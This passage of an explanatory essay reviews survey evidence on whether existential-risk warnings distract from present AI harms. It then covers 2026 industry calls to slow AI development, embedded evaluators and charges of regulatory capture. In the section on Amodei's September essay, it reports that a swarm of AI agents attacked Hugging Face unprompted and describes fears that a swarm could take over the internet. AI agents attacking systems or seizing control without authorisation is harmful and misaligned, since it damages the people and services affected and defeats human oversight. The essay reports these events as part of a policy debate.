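| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only sign of distraction comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter slightly less, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger Study 3. Study 3 had no British participants, so the effect could be confined to Britain, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Participants in every group of Study 3 also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

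This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about whether risks compete for limited attention, because a survey respondent can give every danger the highest rating, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

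*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction, accepting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". On present evidence, the argument that readers are distracted is weak, and any such effect on institutions remains unproven.

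### The executives' warnings in 2026

By 2026 Amodei had written the most on this subject of the three executives. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei's January essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz read the essay as both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement", much as critics had read the 2023 signatures.

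Amodei's position changed in September, months after Edwards had left Ars Technica. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

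Amodei still thought that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This view is consistent with his signing the extinction statement, which called for making the risk a priority but didn't call for a delay. The distraction argument also applies less well to his new warning than to the old one, because part of the new warning is based on an attack that had already happened.

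He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating limits among democratic countries and then seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all backed the general direction within nine hours. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

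The old suspicion returned as a charge of "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the call was just another bid for capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more generous version of the case. He believed that Amodei was sincere, but argued that all his proposals benefited Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". (Altman, whom Karpf trusted less, had just said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.)

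Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei had compared the role to that of supervisors inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there. Karpf predicted that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thought the result would resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company and failed to stop its fraud.

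Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly met this objection in November by outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the plan would impose a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help develop the next, and let the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

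Legally binding rules would address Karpf's complaint about voluntary monitoring, but not his objection to letting the industry design its own oversight. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, repeated the charge of regulatory capture on different grounds. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. This argument is stronger than his September dare because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Its strength does depend on which models a law would cover. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

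Anthropic had meanwhile begun working with embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. These measures went further than the extinction statement required of any signatory, but the training delay was far shorter than the six-month pause the earlier letter had sought. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had no new law on the subject.
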